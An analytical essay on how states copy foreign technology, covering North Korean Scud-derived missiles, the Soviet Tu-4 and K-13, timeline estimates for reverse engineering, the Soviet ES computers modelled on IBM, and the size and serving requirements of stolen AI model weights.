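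The Nodong's shape also suggests that documents or people contributed to its design. The nuclear version of the Scud-B is about 20 centimetres longer than the conventional one because of an extra section at the base of the warhead. Elleman and Werk report that the Nodong shares this feature, although North Korea never had the nuclear Scud. If so, whoever designed the Nodong probably started from Soviet plans, not an Egyptian missile. That would rule out the simplest version of the standard account, in which North Koreans measured a Scud and enlarged it, but not Bermudez's version, in which Russians helped them.

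Schmucker and Schiller go further and suggest that the Nodong is a forgotten Soviet missile. They found that a drawing in a 2001 Russian textbook, published in connection with a course on rocket production in Iran, matches the dimensions of the Nodong's engine. But by 2001 Iran had been receiving Nodongs or their parts for years, and a Russian teaching Iranians to make rockets would naturally have used that engine as an example. Pollack objects in Arms Control Wonk that nobody has produced convincing evidence of a Nodong in Russia.

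### Foreign engineers

In October 1992 Russian authorities at a Moscow airport stopped a group of technical specialists from boarding a flight to North Korea. Some came from the Makeyev design bureau, which had developed the Scud and the SS-N-6. This is the best-documented sign of Russian involvement, but Schmucker and Schiller admit that nobody knows whether the specialists reached North Korea another way.

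It is also uncertain why North Korea wanted the engineers. Elleman and Werk doubt that they could have designed the Nodong, because North Korea had apparently already tried to launch one in 1990, although colleagues of theirs may have gone to North Korea earlier. Wertz and Lewis connect the engineers with the SS-N-6. Pollack rejects most of Schmucker's theory but accepts that Makeyev staff helped North Korea copy that missile.

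Foreign staff may be present whether a country buys its missiles or makes them, so their presence does not prove a purchase. Russians might have been sent to teach soldiers how to fuel and fire a finished weapon, or to teach factory workers how to weld an engine. An analyst should find out what jobs the visitors held before. Instructors from a missile brigade suggest a purchase, while welders, metallurgists and inspectors suggest an attempt to start production, as when a Shenzhen laboratory hired retired ASML engineers.

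### Output over time

Measured output over several years should be an excellent test of whether North Korea copied the missile or bought it, because a purchased stock runs down while a factory can keep producing. Published estimates of Hwasong-5 production vary widely. Hayes cites one of about 50 missiles a year and another of 88 to 110. Bermudez starts with four or five a month and raises the figure to eight or ten for 1987 and 1988, reasoning that North Korea could not otherwise have supplied both its customers and its own army.

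That reasoning is circular if the question is whether North Korea made the missiles. It assumes that every missile North Korea sold came from its own factory, then uses the sales to calculate the factory's output. North Korea could have exported the same number of missiles from a stock of Soviet-made Scuds without producing any itself.

Purchases of materials are a better guide. Bermudez reports that North Korea imported a special stainless steel from the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to make the Hwasong-6 lighter, and a reseller would have no use for such steel. North Korea was also still introducing new kinds of Scud long after Soviet production ended. Schiller and Schmucker (2016) reconstructed an extended-range version and found that its acceleration matched what a standard Scud-B engine would produce. The engine burned for 127.8 seconds, which they took to be the limit of the original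 Soviet control system. North Korea had changed the body but apparently not the engine or the guidance.

### Perhaps a mixed missile

That pattern suggests how both sides could be partly right. North Korea may have made the bodies and tanks, which are mostly sheet-metal work, and for many years fitted them with engines and guidance systems it had bought. Bermudez supposes this for the 1984 prototypes, and he thinks some production missiles had guidance sets obtained secretly from the Soviet Union or its customers. Schmucker and Schiller accept that North Korea may have made simpler components under Russian guidance, and their main disagreement with Bermudez is about the engine.

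A mixed missile would explain why North Korea's Scuds performed so much like Soviet ones after so few flights, and why it also imported steel and traded in drawings. It would not explain who supplied the hundreds of engines needed. But a few crates of engines and gyroscopes are easier to hide than a complete missile, and a supplier could more easily deny knowing what they were for.

The mixture may also have changed over time. Postol (2018) argues that Russian engineers founded North Korea's rocket industry but that North Koreans have since learned their skills. He points to the Taepodong-1, a satellite launcher that flew once, in 1998. Its second stage probably used an engine from a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Schmucker and Schiller cite this unusual engine as a sign that the rocket was foreign, while Postol admires the ingenuity of whoever chose it. Both may be correct, because fitting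 a bought engine into a new rocket takes engineering skill, though less than making the engine.

### The Musudan and the missiles of 2017

North Korea deployed the Musudan without flying it and paraded mock-ups in 2010. It began test flights in 2016, and Wertz and Lewis report that only one is believed to have succeeded. They blame the engine, which Soviet designers had submerged in the fuel tank to make the missile short enough for a submarine. North Korea had also lengthened the missile, and Elleman and Werk had warned that without flight tests, fewer than half of the missiles might reach their targets.

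The failures support both sides of the argument about the Scuds. They show what happens when North Korea does change a missile, which makes the smooth introduction of the Hwasong-6 and the Nodong look more suspicious. But they also show that North Korea was willing to deploy a missile for years without testing it, as defenders of the standard account had said. The SS-N-6 was also a much more advanced design than the Scud, so a country might be able to copy the Scud but not the SS-N-6.

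In 2017 North Korea flew three new missiles, two of them with intercontinental range. Their main engine resembles the RD-250, which Soviet engineers had tested exhaustively. North Korea announced only a couple of ground tests before using it. Elleman concluded that it had probably imported the engines. An American official replied that intelligence suggested North Korea could make them itself.

Later evidence supports the official, at least on production. North Korea has used versions of the engine in a larger intercontinental missile and apparently in a space rocket, which failed twice in 2023 before reaching orbit that November. A small stock of imported engines would not support so many designs for long. North Korea had also sought information as well as hardware. In 2011 Ukraine arrested two North Koreans who had approached an employee of the bureau behind the RD-250 for secret information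 about rocket engines. If others succeeded, North Korea would have made its copy with the help of stolen documents, which is easier than copying from a specimen alone.

Expert opinion has shifted more than once. American intelligence analysts were sceptical when Schmucker first proposed his theory. Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Schmucker and Schiller on Nork Missiles* (2010) that he had been sceptical but had become interested. By 2024 he described the engines of the Scud, the SS-N-6 and the new missiles as three Soviet designs that North Korea had reverse engineered.

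Physical evidence is now easier to get. The Republic of Agora (2024) notes that analysts can study wreckage from the seabed and, more recently, from North Korean missile strike sites in Ukraine. Date codes on the electronics can show that a missile is too new to have come from old Soviet stock. But the missiles in Ukraine are newer, solid-fuel types, so they reveal little about who made a Scud engine in 1987.

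An old Hwasong-5 would be much more helpful. According to Bermudez, the Emirates still had its missiles in storage in 1998 and was wondering how to get rid of them. He also mentions speculation that the Emirati purchase was partly an American intelligence operation to obtain North Korean weapons. If so, someone in the US government may have known for decades whether the engines were Soviet.

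## Estimating how long a copy will take

An analyst who concludes that a rival is copying a weapon rather than buying it still has to estimate when the copy will be ready. The estimate depends heavily on which events are chosen as the start and end. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Soviet Union with producing flyable copies of the B-29 in two years, which is right if measured from the order to copy in June 1945 to the first flight in May 1947. But the first B-29 had landed near Vladivostok ten months before the order, and Soviet regiments did not begin to receive the copy, the Tu-4, in quantity until 1949. The process took about five years from capture to large-scale service.

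Capture is usually the better starting point for the estimate, because a government often knows when it lost a weapon but seldom knows when a rival decided to copy it. The end point depends on what the estimate is for. The first working copy gives useful warning, and outsiders can often detect it because someone has to fly or fire it. A government that wants to know when it might face the copy in a war needs the date of serial production.

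### Seven attempts compared

| Copy | Specimens | Outside help | Copier's industry | Capture to first working example | Capture to serial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JB-2 flying bomb (United States) | Parts of several | Plans that came with the parts | Very strong | 3 months | Under 9 months |
| K-13 air-to-air missile (Soviet Union) | At least 1 | Possibly stolen plans | Strong | 2 years or less | About 4 years |
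| Tu-4 bomber (Soviet Union) | 3 intact, 1 wrecked | Manuals, but nobody from Boeing | Strong in airframes, weak in electronics | 2 years 10 months | About 5 years |
| R-1 ballistic missile (Soviet Union) | Many, with a production line | German documents and engineers | Strong, but new to large rockets | About 3 years | About 5 years |
| Hwasong-5 ballistic missile (North Korea) | 2 or more | Disputed | Weak | 1 to 8 years | 3 to 10 years |
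| WS-10 fighter engine (China) | Plenty from 1992 | Licence to build the fighter | Growing | Uncertain | 19 years or more |
| Scud ballistic missile (Iraq) | Hundreds | Uncertain | Weak | Never | Never |

The K-13 is a Soviet copy of the Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile. In September 1958 Taiwanese fighters fired Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17s, and one missile lodged in a MiG without exploding. China later gave the Soviet Union a captured Sidewinder. The K-13 was in limited service by 1960, and an improved version went into widespread production in 1962. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sidewinder* reports that the Soviet engineers used stolen plans and copied the missile so faithfully that the K-13 had the same part numbers. A Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow leaked information about the Sidewinder, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the missile from China. If the engineers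 also had plans, the two years they took are a poor guide to how long it takes to copy a missile from a specimen alone.

In the four cases with reasonably firm dates, reaching serial production took one and a half to three times as long as making the first working example. Part of the extra time goes on fitting out factories, which is slow even after the reverse engineering is finished. In 1947 the Soviet government ordered a second factory, at Kuibyshev, to build the Tu-4. Kazan had already built the bomber from the same drawings, but Kuibyshev's first aircraft did not fly until February 1949, according to Nuclear Companion, 14 to 26 months after the order. Testing also takes time, and flight tests of the Tu-4 continued through 1949, according to FAS.

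The Hwasong-5 is almost useless for estimating how long a copy takes, because nobody outside the programme knows when it began. Estimates of when Egypt's Scuds arrived in North Korea differ by as much as seven years. The end date is also vague, since a National Committee on North Korea briefing (NCNK 2017) puts mass production "a few years" after the first test in 1984. With both dates so uncertain, the case fits almost any theory, and it is also unclear whether the missile was really a copy.

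### The B-29's own development

The US Army Air Corps asked manufacturers for a long-range bomber on 29 January 1940. Boeing submitted its design in May and received an order for prototypes in August. The first B-29 flew on 21 September 1942, and B-29s flew their first combat mission, a raid on Bangkok, on 5 June 1944.

| Stage | B-29, from specification | Tu-4, from order | Tu-4 as a share of the B-29 |
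|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | 32 months | 23 months | 72% |
| Combat (B-29) or large-scale service (Tu-4) | 52 months | About 48 months | About 92% |

The Soviet engineers reached the first flight in less than three-quarters of the time Boeing had needed, but they had lost most of that advantage by the time the bomber was in service. Copying saved them much of the design work but little of the work of getting factories to build the aircraft properly.

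The comparison is a little unfair to the copiers. The Americans were at war and accepted risks that a peacetime air force would not. Boeing flew the first B-29 before anyone had designed many of its key systems. By the end of 1943 the factories had delivered almost 100 aircraft, of which 15 were fit to fly. In the spring of 1944 mechanics had to rebuild 150 B-29s in five weeks so that the first units could go overseas. Boeing had also been studying pressurised bombers since 1938, so the original took about six years if that work is included.

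A larger problem is that the B-29's history reflects the abilities of American industry, which Stalin did not have. He had to choose between a copy, which took about four years, and a Soviet design, which might have taken five to eight. An analyst should therefore use the copier's own recent projects to estimate how long it would need to develop a similar weapon alone, and then estimate how much of that time the specimen saves.

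### How much time imitation saves companies

The best measurements of how much copying saves come from civilian industry. In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first study to measure the cost and time of legal imitation. It covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates for the other 14.

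Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, counts imitation time from the start of the imitator's applied research until its product goes on sale. Imitation cost includes research, prototypes, plant, equipment and the expense of starting production and marketing. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

The ratios vary widely around these averages. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that only about half of the products had a time ratio between 0.40 and 1.00, and some imitators took longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the imitations were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products, and its patents did not disclose that know-how.

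These ratios probably understate how long a state will take to copy a weapon. Mansfield's imitators were mostly established firms in the innovator's own industry, while a state usually copies because it is behind. Companies can also buy as many examples of a product as they like, but Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, point out that export controls keep most weapons from potential enemies. They add that Japanese and South Korean firms learned to reverse engineer partly through contracts that gave them blueprints and staff exchanges, which a hostile state can seldom get.

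States have some advantages over companies. They can ignore patents, although the firms in Mansfield's study estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%. A government can also give a copy priority over everything else in its factories, and it does not have to make a profit.

Cheung and colleagues also cite a 1985 CIA assessment based on classified Soviet documents. The CIA judged that stolen Western technology could shorten an advanced Soviet weapons project by up to two years, and one at an early stage by up to five. The difference makes sense, because an early project has more design work left to save. Both figures are maximums, and they describe Soviet designs that borrowed from Western technology, not whole copies. The Reagan administration was also arguing for tighter export controls then, so the CIA was under little pressure to choose low numbers.

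### What lengthens or shortens the work

How long a copy takes depends most on whether the copier can already make the hardest part. China, for example, could reproduce the airframe of the Russian Su-27 but, according to INSS, still had to fit imported engines. An estimate for the whole weapon should therefore be based on its slowest part, unless the copier can buy that part or already has a substitute, as Tupolev did.

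The K-13 missile suggests much the same. The Soviet Union gave China the technology in 1962, as part of a deal for MiG-21 fighters, and China finished testing its own version in 1967. China took five years with Soviet help, while Soviet engineers had taken two at most, perhaps working from a single captured missile. The two governments were quarrelling by then and China was in political turmoil, which must account for some of the delay.

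The estimate depends next on how much error the hardest part can tolerate and how long that part has to last. These two requirements are largely why the Americans could copy the V-1 in three months while China spent decades on a fighter engine.

Help from the original makers is the third most important factor. It can greatly shorten the work on particular parts, as in the Chinese laboratory that hired former ASML engineers, but the R-1 took as long as the Tu-4 even though its builders had far more such help. The project's priority matters somewhat less. Tu-4 workers worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the bomber still took about four years from the order to reach its regiments in large numbers.

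Extra specimens matter least to the estimate once the copier has enough to dismantle one and keep another whole. According to Schmucker and Schiller, the Soviet Union shipped almost 1,000 Scuds to Iraq, but United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had not managed to reproduce the missile.

Any such ranking is partly guesswork because there are so few cases. The top and bottom places are easier to defend than the order in the middle.

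### The copies nobody hears about

Successful copies are easier to learn about than failed ones. The Tu-4 flew over Moscow in front of foreign observers, and its engineers later wrote memoirs. A copy that never works leaves a few files in a ministry, and officials there have every reason to keep them secret. The world knows about Iraq's failures mainly because Iraq lost a war and had to let inspectors in. Other states have presumably failed without outsiders finding out.

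Counting only successful projects makes copying look quicker than it is. Suppose ten states try to copy a missile. Five succeed, after three, four, five, seven and nine years, and the other five give up. A historian who has heard only of the successes will report an average of 5.6 years, but a state starting such a project has only an even chance of finishing within nine.

Unfinished projects are also hard to classify. An analyst could reasonably have listed the WS-10 as a failure in 2011 and would have called it a slow success ten years later. Mansfield and his colleagues partly avoided this problem by including products that nobody had yet imitated. But for those products they had to rely on the innovators' guesses about how long imitation would take, which assumed that a rival would eventually succeed.

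The record can also make copying look harder than it is. Easy copies, such as a mortar copied in six months, attract little attention, and scholars who think imitation has become harder, such as Gilli and Gilli, study stealth fighters. For a weapon of moderate difficulty, failures missing from the record are probably the bigger problem, because a government that succeeds usually wants its neighbours to know.

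### A worked estimate

Imagine a state that obtains five complete anti-ship missiles, each with a small jet engine and a radar that finds the target. It gets no documents and no foreign engineers. Its factories make artillery rockets and simple drones, and overhaul jet engines but have never built one. Judging by its earlier projects, it would need about ten years to develop a similar missile on its own.

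Mansfield's average ratio of 0.70 gives an estimate of seven years to serial production, and the range from 0.40 to 1.00 gives four to ten years. Estimating each stage of the work separately provides a check. The figures below, in months, are judgements informed by the earlier cases.

| Stage | Short | Long | Reasons for the short and long figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the missiles and deciding to copy | 3 | 12 | The government is in a hurry, or it hesitates as Moscow did over the B-29 |
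| Dismantling, drawings and materials | 6 | 18 | Local materials will do, or laboratories must identify and reproduce new ones |
| Making and flying a working copy | 12 | 30 | Engineers can adapt a drone engine, or they must learn to make turbine blades |
| Flight trials | 12 | 30 | Few failures, or many |
| Starting serial production | 9 | 30 | Factories prepare during the trials, or suppliers cannot hold the tolerances |
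| **Total** | **42** | **120** | |

The figures for flight trials are based on a dozen flights, which Schmucker and Schiller consider the minimum even for experienced countries. At one flight a month, the trials take a year. Schmucker and Schiller also report that about half of early flights fail. If six flights fail and each failure delays the next flight by three months, the trials take two and a half years.

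The first working copy would therefore fly about two to five years after capture, and serial production would begin after three and a half to ten years. With five missiles, the engineers can dismantle two, keep one whole as a reference and fire two to learn how the original behaves. Ten more missiles would save a few months at most, because the engine and the radar would be no easier to make.

The full range is too wide if the stages are independent, since good or bad luck will seldom strike all five. Suppose each stage has an 80% chance of falling between its short and long figures, with the midpoint most likely. The midpoints add up to 81 months. For independent stages with roughly normal distributions, the uncertainty in the total is the square root of the sum of the squared half-ranges:

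√(4.5² + 6² + 9² + 9² + 10.5²) ≈ 18 months

That gives an 80% range of about 63 to 99 months, or five to eight years. But the stages are not independent, because poor suppliers would slow nearly all of them. The range should therefore be wider than five to eight years, but narrower than three and a half to ten.

All these figures assume the copy succeeds. If 30% of attempts never reach serial production, which is a guess, half of all attempts will have reached it only when about 71% of the successful ones have. That raises the middle estimate from just under seven years to between seven and a half and eight.

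The analyst should also update the estimate as time passes. Under the assumptions above, at most about one successful project in ten would go five years without a flight. If failed projects never fly, the chance that a project has failed rises from 30% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10), or about 81%, after five years without one. Intelligence officers who expected a copy by then should ask whether it is coming at all, rather than move the date back by a year or two.

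## Whether copying teaches the copier to design

A copy that takes seven years may still be worthwhile if the engineers who made it can then design the next weapon themselves. Otherwise, the copier has to find another specimen and start again. Soviet missile and bomber engineers moved on from American originals to new designs within a few years, while Soviet computer engineers were still following IBM after two decades.

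### The K-13 and the bombers after the Tu-4

Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer of the bureau responsible for the K-13, compared the American Sidewinder missile to a university course in building missiles. He said the Sidewinder had also changed how his colleagues approached production. He probably meant it, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his bureau's debt to an American missile.

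The K-13 was such a close copy of the Sidewinder that NATO specialists who examined captured examples found they could swap parts between the two and the missile would still work. But Soviet engineers soon began to change it. In 1962 they started on a version that homed on radar reflections instead of heat, and it entered service in 1967. Later in the decade they developed the K-13M, which had a cooled and more sensitive seeker, a new fuse and more propellant. These versions show that the engineers understood the missile well enough to improve it, but since both had American counterparts, they don't show that the engineers could have invented it.

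These engineers also had experience with missiles. The Soviet Union had been developing air-to-air missiles since 1951 and had one in service by 1957. It had started work on another, the K-8, three years before China obtained its first Sidewinder. A country that had never built a guided missile would have learned much less from the same Sidewinder.

Andrei Tupolev already knew how to design bombers, and was working on a long-range one, when Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29 as the Tu-4. In February 1948, a month before the air force accepted its first Tu-4, his bureau began work on an enlarged version, the Tu-80. The government cancelled the Tu-80 in 1949 in favour of the more ambitious Tu-85, which flew in January 1951. The Tu-85 was over 50% heavier than the B-29 and had nearly twice the range. That September it flew 9,020 kilometres, dropping five tonnes of bombs during the flight, and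 landed with enough fuel for another 3,000. But Soviet-built MiG-15 jets were shooting down B-29s over Korea, and the government abandoned the Tu-85 for the Tu-95, a much faster turboprop bomber that is still in service.

The Tu-85 had new Soviet engines and a new, longer wing, although a published list of wing sections still shows a Boeing section for it. Its gun turrets and much of its other equipment came from late Tu-4s. Equipment had been the main cause of delay in copying the B-29, and Tupolev could now start with equipment he had lacked in 1945. Copying the bomber seems to have helped him more by giving him better equipment and suppliers than by teaching him to design.

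Historians of Soviet aviation often claim that building the Tu-4 also modernised the industries that supplied it and the way the state managed large projects. This is plausible, because the bomber needed new materials and equipment from hundreds of plants. But Soviet industry was also absorbing German machine tools and starting large radar and missile programmes in the same years, so nobody can say how much it would have improved without the bomber.

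### Why the Soviet bloc copied IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Customers who outgrew one model could buy a larger one without rewriting their software. Soviet users had nothing comparable. Goodman explains in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) that they had to write most of their own programs and maintain their own machines, and that they modified the machines so much that even owners of the same model often couldn't share software.

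The Soviet answer was the ES family, named from the Russian for "unified system" and usually called Ryad in the West. In January 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended that the family adopt the System/360's architecture, meaning the instructions that programs use and the rules for connecting other equipment. The main purpose was to run IBM's software. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn told officials that Soviet software had reached roughly the American level of 1960, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's chief designer from 1977. Soviet mathematicians had also found that programs for the IBM architecture needed only one-third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs for two leading Soviet machines.

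V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, gives a similar reason in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He recalls that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write a full set of system software, such as operating systems and translators for programming languages. A new Soviet architecture would therefore have had little software to run.

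Some Soviet specialists thought it degrading to copy IBM, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). The best-known dissenter was Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural computers, the nearest Soviet equivalent to the System/360, and was in charge of ES software. In 1969 he proposed following British and German machines instead. These were much like IBM's, but their makers were ready to help. When ministers and academicians kept to IBM that December, he left the project. His argument was good, since help from the original makers can greatly shorten a copier's work. Levin replies that the government never provided the foreign currency for a licence, and that IBM's documentation was much more complete and easier to get.

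### Seven years behind

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the programme somewhat reluctantly. Their engineers and their Soviet counterparts copied the System/360's architecture but not its hardware, so they had to design their own circuits to carry out IBM's instructions. Goodman calls this functional duplication and notes that nobody had copied a major computer down to its components. The work took the bloc as long as it had taken IBM.

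Production was the main difficulty. In 1967 Soviet factories were not mass-producing integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, or the layered circuit boards that connect them. The CIA thought that secretly acquired IBM machines had probably helped engineers to build prototypes, but would not make it easier to go from the laboratory to mass production. It estimated that 3,000 of the simpler ES computers would need 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. Total Soviet output in 1972 was 30 to 40 million, and the armed forces wanted many of those.

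A senior planner had promised 12,000 to 15,000 modern computers between 1971 and 1975. By the end of 1975 Soviet and Bulgarian factories had built 1,025 ES machines, according to Przhijalkovskiy. The table compares the year IBM announced each architecture with Przhijalkovskiy's date for the first ES computers to use it.

| IBM architecture | Announced | First ES computers completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
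| System/360 | 1964 | ES-1020, 1971 | 7 years |
| System/370 | 1970 | ES-1035 and ES-1060, 1977 | 7 years |
| System/370-XA | 1981 | ES-1181, 1995 (partial) | 14 years |

The collapse of the Soviet Union explains much of the last delay, and the factory built only one ES-1181. But the programme was already in trouble. In the late 1970s the designers had planned a group of computers around more densely packed chips, and they had to abandon most of the work because Soviet industry could not supply the chips in time.

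Part of each delay was waiting for IBM. The bloc's chief designers first discussed their answer to the System/370 in July 1972, two years after IBM announced it, and finished the first machines five years later. An industry that starts each copy two years late and takes five years to build it will stay seven years behind, however many generations it copies. IBM replaced the System/360 after six years, so the first ES computers were already out of date when they appeared.

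The starting date of the first family is less certain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet academician had leaked the decision to follow the System/360 about ten years earlier. If so, the engineers started sooner and took longer to build the machines, but the total delay is the same.

### Whether copying caused the lag

The Soviet Union was already far behind in computing when it chose to copy IBM. According to Goodman, American companies had stopped making vacuum-tube computers by the early 1960s, but the transistor version of an important Soviet military computer did not appear until late 1964. IBM built over 14,000 computers of one series between 1960 and 1963, while the Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 of the military computer, counting both versions, in about 15 years. Goodman thinks the Soviet armed forces could have had better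 computers sooner if they had pressed for them.

A Polish computer, the ES-1032, is the best evidence that the problem was mainly the components. Engineers in Wrocław gave it the same architecture as the Soviet models but used a full range of chips from the American company Texas Instruments, which Soviet rules forbade. They finished it in 1974, two years before the Soviet ES-1033. Przhijalkovskiy gives figures for both.

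| | ES-1032 (Poland) | ES-1033 (Soviet Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Power supply | 23 kVA | 40 kVA |
| Floor space | 80 m² | 120 m² |
| Cabinets for processor and memory | 1 | 3 |

The two machines were about equally fast, but the Polish one was much smaller and used far less power. Przhijalkovskiy concludes that only the quality of the components can explain the difference. He had spent his career defending the choice of architecture, so he had a reason to blame the chip industry. The Polish team also used better circuit boards and a newer kind of memory. But these were manufacturing advantages too, and they count against the idea that IBM's architecture held the Soviet machines back.

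Fujitsu of Japan and Amdahl, an American firm founded by a chief architect of the System/360, also adopted IBM's architecture. By the mid-1970s they were selling compatible computers with denser chips than IBM was using. They had advantages that the Soviet bloc lacked, including Amdahl's inside knowledge, good suppliers and customers who could buy from IBM instead. Even so, their success shows that a copier of IBM's architecture did not have to stay seven years behind.

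The case against copying is that it discouraged the Soviet bloc from deciding for itself what to build. In 1973 the CIA predicted that producing ES computers would keep the Soviet industry inferior, because Soviet factories tended to keep making a design unchanged once they had it. That was partly wrong, since two more generations of ES computers followed. Goodman made the better criticism that Soviet leaders had few ideas of their own about what to do with computers, and seemed to have little choice but to see what the Americans did next. He also thought Soviet computer scientists were repeating mistakes that others had already made. But he had seen little of the most secret Soviet installations, which were probably the best equipped.

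In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin rejects the charge of direct copying, arguing that the engineers adopted an international standard and did their own work within it. He admits that the computers were not reliable enough and that the factories coordinated badly. Some of the software was original, including a Czechoslovak and Hungarian operating system. But Przhijalkovskiy writes that when Soviet engineers produced another operating system for the third ES generation, many users, especially government organisations, preferred IBM's.

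Following IBM probably explains the two or three years of waiting in each delay, while most of the rest came from weak production. A Soviet architecture would have needed the same chips and disk drives and had much less software. It might have suited some Soviet users better, but nobody built one on a large enough scale to find out.

### What separates training from dependence

Rebuilding the production process is good training for manufacturers, and the computers are almost as good an example of this as the bomber. By the late 1970s a plant in Minsk, built with a French company for $55 million, could make a million eight-layer circuit boards a year. The Soviet Union and Bulgaria eventually produced nearly 17,000 ES computers, compared with 325 machines of Rameev's last Ural series. A state that only operated captured machines would have gained none of this capacity. But both the bomber and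 the computer programmes had to rebuild production, so that training can't explain why one led to new designs sooner than the other.

Keeping a design team at work on its own projects during a copying programme is not enough to ensure successful original designs. A Moscow institute went on designing Elbrus supercomputers outside the ES programme, but these were so late that in the 1980s the ES designers began a supercomputer themselves. Goodman thought that even the first Elbrus followed an American machine. Whether such a team is necessary is a guess. Tupolev had a successor to the Tu-4 under way before the Tu-4 was in service, and Soviet missile engineers had their own projects throughout, so neither the bomber nor the missile programme shows what happens when a state stops its own design work altogether.

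There is better evidence that it matters how quickly the original's maker moves on. American crews were still flying B-29s in combat in 1950, so Tupolev had a few years to improve a bomber that was still useful. The ES engineers finished their first computer a year after IBM had announced the original's replacement. But Fujitsu kept up with IBM, so the maker's speed matters only relative to the copier's.

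The reason for copying may matter even more. Tupolev could put new engines and a new wing on the Tu-85 regardless of Boeing's plans, but an ES designer who departed from IBM's architecture would have lost the software that had justified the copy. According to Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's planners around 1980 valued the world's software for that architecture at $200 billion, and their own users' software at $10 to $12 billion. Each new generation gave them more reason to keep IBM's architecture, even if they had the skill to design their own.

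Customers may also be part of the explanation, though this is harder to test. The Soviet air force could refuse faulty Tu-4s until the factory fixed them, but ordinary computer users had no such power. Goodman reports that plants were rewarded mainly for the number of processors they built, and that some repairs took a year. Engineers who seldom hear what is wrong with a copy learn little from it, even if they have reproduced the original well.

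## What a thief can do with a stolen trained model

Soviet-bloc engineers took seven years to build a computer that could run IBM's programs, but they could copy the programs exactly. A trained AI model is more like the programs than the computer, because its weights are a file that a thief can copy exactly.

### A file compared with a bomber

The table compares the Soviet copying of the B-29 with the copying of a model's weights.

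| Step | Copying the B-29 | Copying a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Mills could not roll American sheet sizes, and plants had to learn to make new plastics and wire | Any large enough disk will do |
| Tolerances | Three aircraft could not show how much each part might safely vary | The copy is identical, and a computer can check every digit |
| Tooling | One factory moved or installed 2,600 pieces of equipment | None |
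| Assembly | Hundreds of factories had to make parts that fitted together | Software loads the file onto chips in minutes |
| Testing | Ten months from first flight to acceptance | Days or weeks of standard test questions |
| Crew | Pilots relabelled every switch with the help of a dictionary | Users type requests in ordinary language, while engineers look after the computers |

Soviet engineers learned only part of Boeing's skill from three finished B-29s. An AI developer also needs skilled people to choose data and manage the training, but the weights contain the result of their work, so a thief can use the model without understanding how it was made. The weights are much less useful for learning how to train the next model.

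Soviet factories also needed metal and labour for each of the nearly 1,300 Tu-4s they built, whereas a thief can copy a stolen model repeatedly with almost no additional material or labour.

A thief with a stolen model still has to work out something like a tolerance. Engineers often round a model's weights to save memory, but too much rounding makes the answers worse, and the file doesn't show how much rounding the model can take. The thief can round a copy and test it within a day, whereas a factory that guesses a tolerance wrongly may have to scrap a month's work.

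A stolen model is less complete than a captured B-29, which had its engines and instruments on board, because a file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto the right chips.

### The size of the file

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each one in a single byte. The file is then one terabyte. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, it takes most of a day to move:

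(10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁸ bits a second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

To run the model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. A machine with eight accelerators of 141 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H200, has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model with 128 gigabytes to spare.

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is larger but uses less space per weight. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes.

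| | Example model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| File size | 1 terabyte | 1.56 terabytes |
| Average storage per weight | 1 byte | 0.56 bytes |
| Transfer at 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| Transfer at 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 141-gigabyte accelerators needed to hold it | 8 | 12 |

The spare memory has to hold the text the model is working on, which the model handles in tokens (words or parts of words). LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3, in a common arrangement of eight chips, needs about 27 kilobytes on each chip for every token, plus 54 megabytes for every conversation. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 2.75 gigabytes on each chip. If the example model used memory in the same way, the 16 gigabytes left on each of its chips would hold five such conversations,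 or fewer once the software's own memory use is subtracted.

### Serving one user or ten thousand

Umans, a company that sells access to AI models, ran into this limit with K3. According to its *Kimi K3 from day zero*, two machines with 16 Nvidia B200 chips could hold the model but could safely handle only two long tasks at once. With four, the machines ran out of memory and stopped making progress. Umans switched to 16 newer B300 chips and split the work so that one machine processed the requests and the other generated the answers. In a deliberately harsh test, this pair handled 64 requests at once and produced at least 32 tokens a second for each user.

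At that rate, 10,000 simultaneous requests would need about 2,500 B300 chips. Better software would reduce the number, but the installation would still be large and expensive. Moonshot recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

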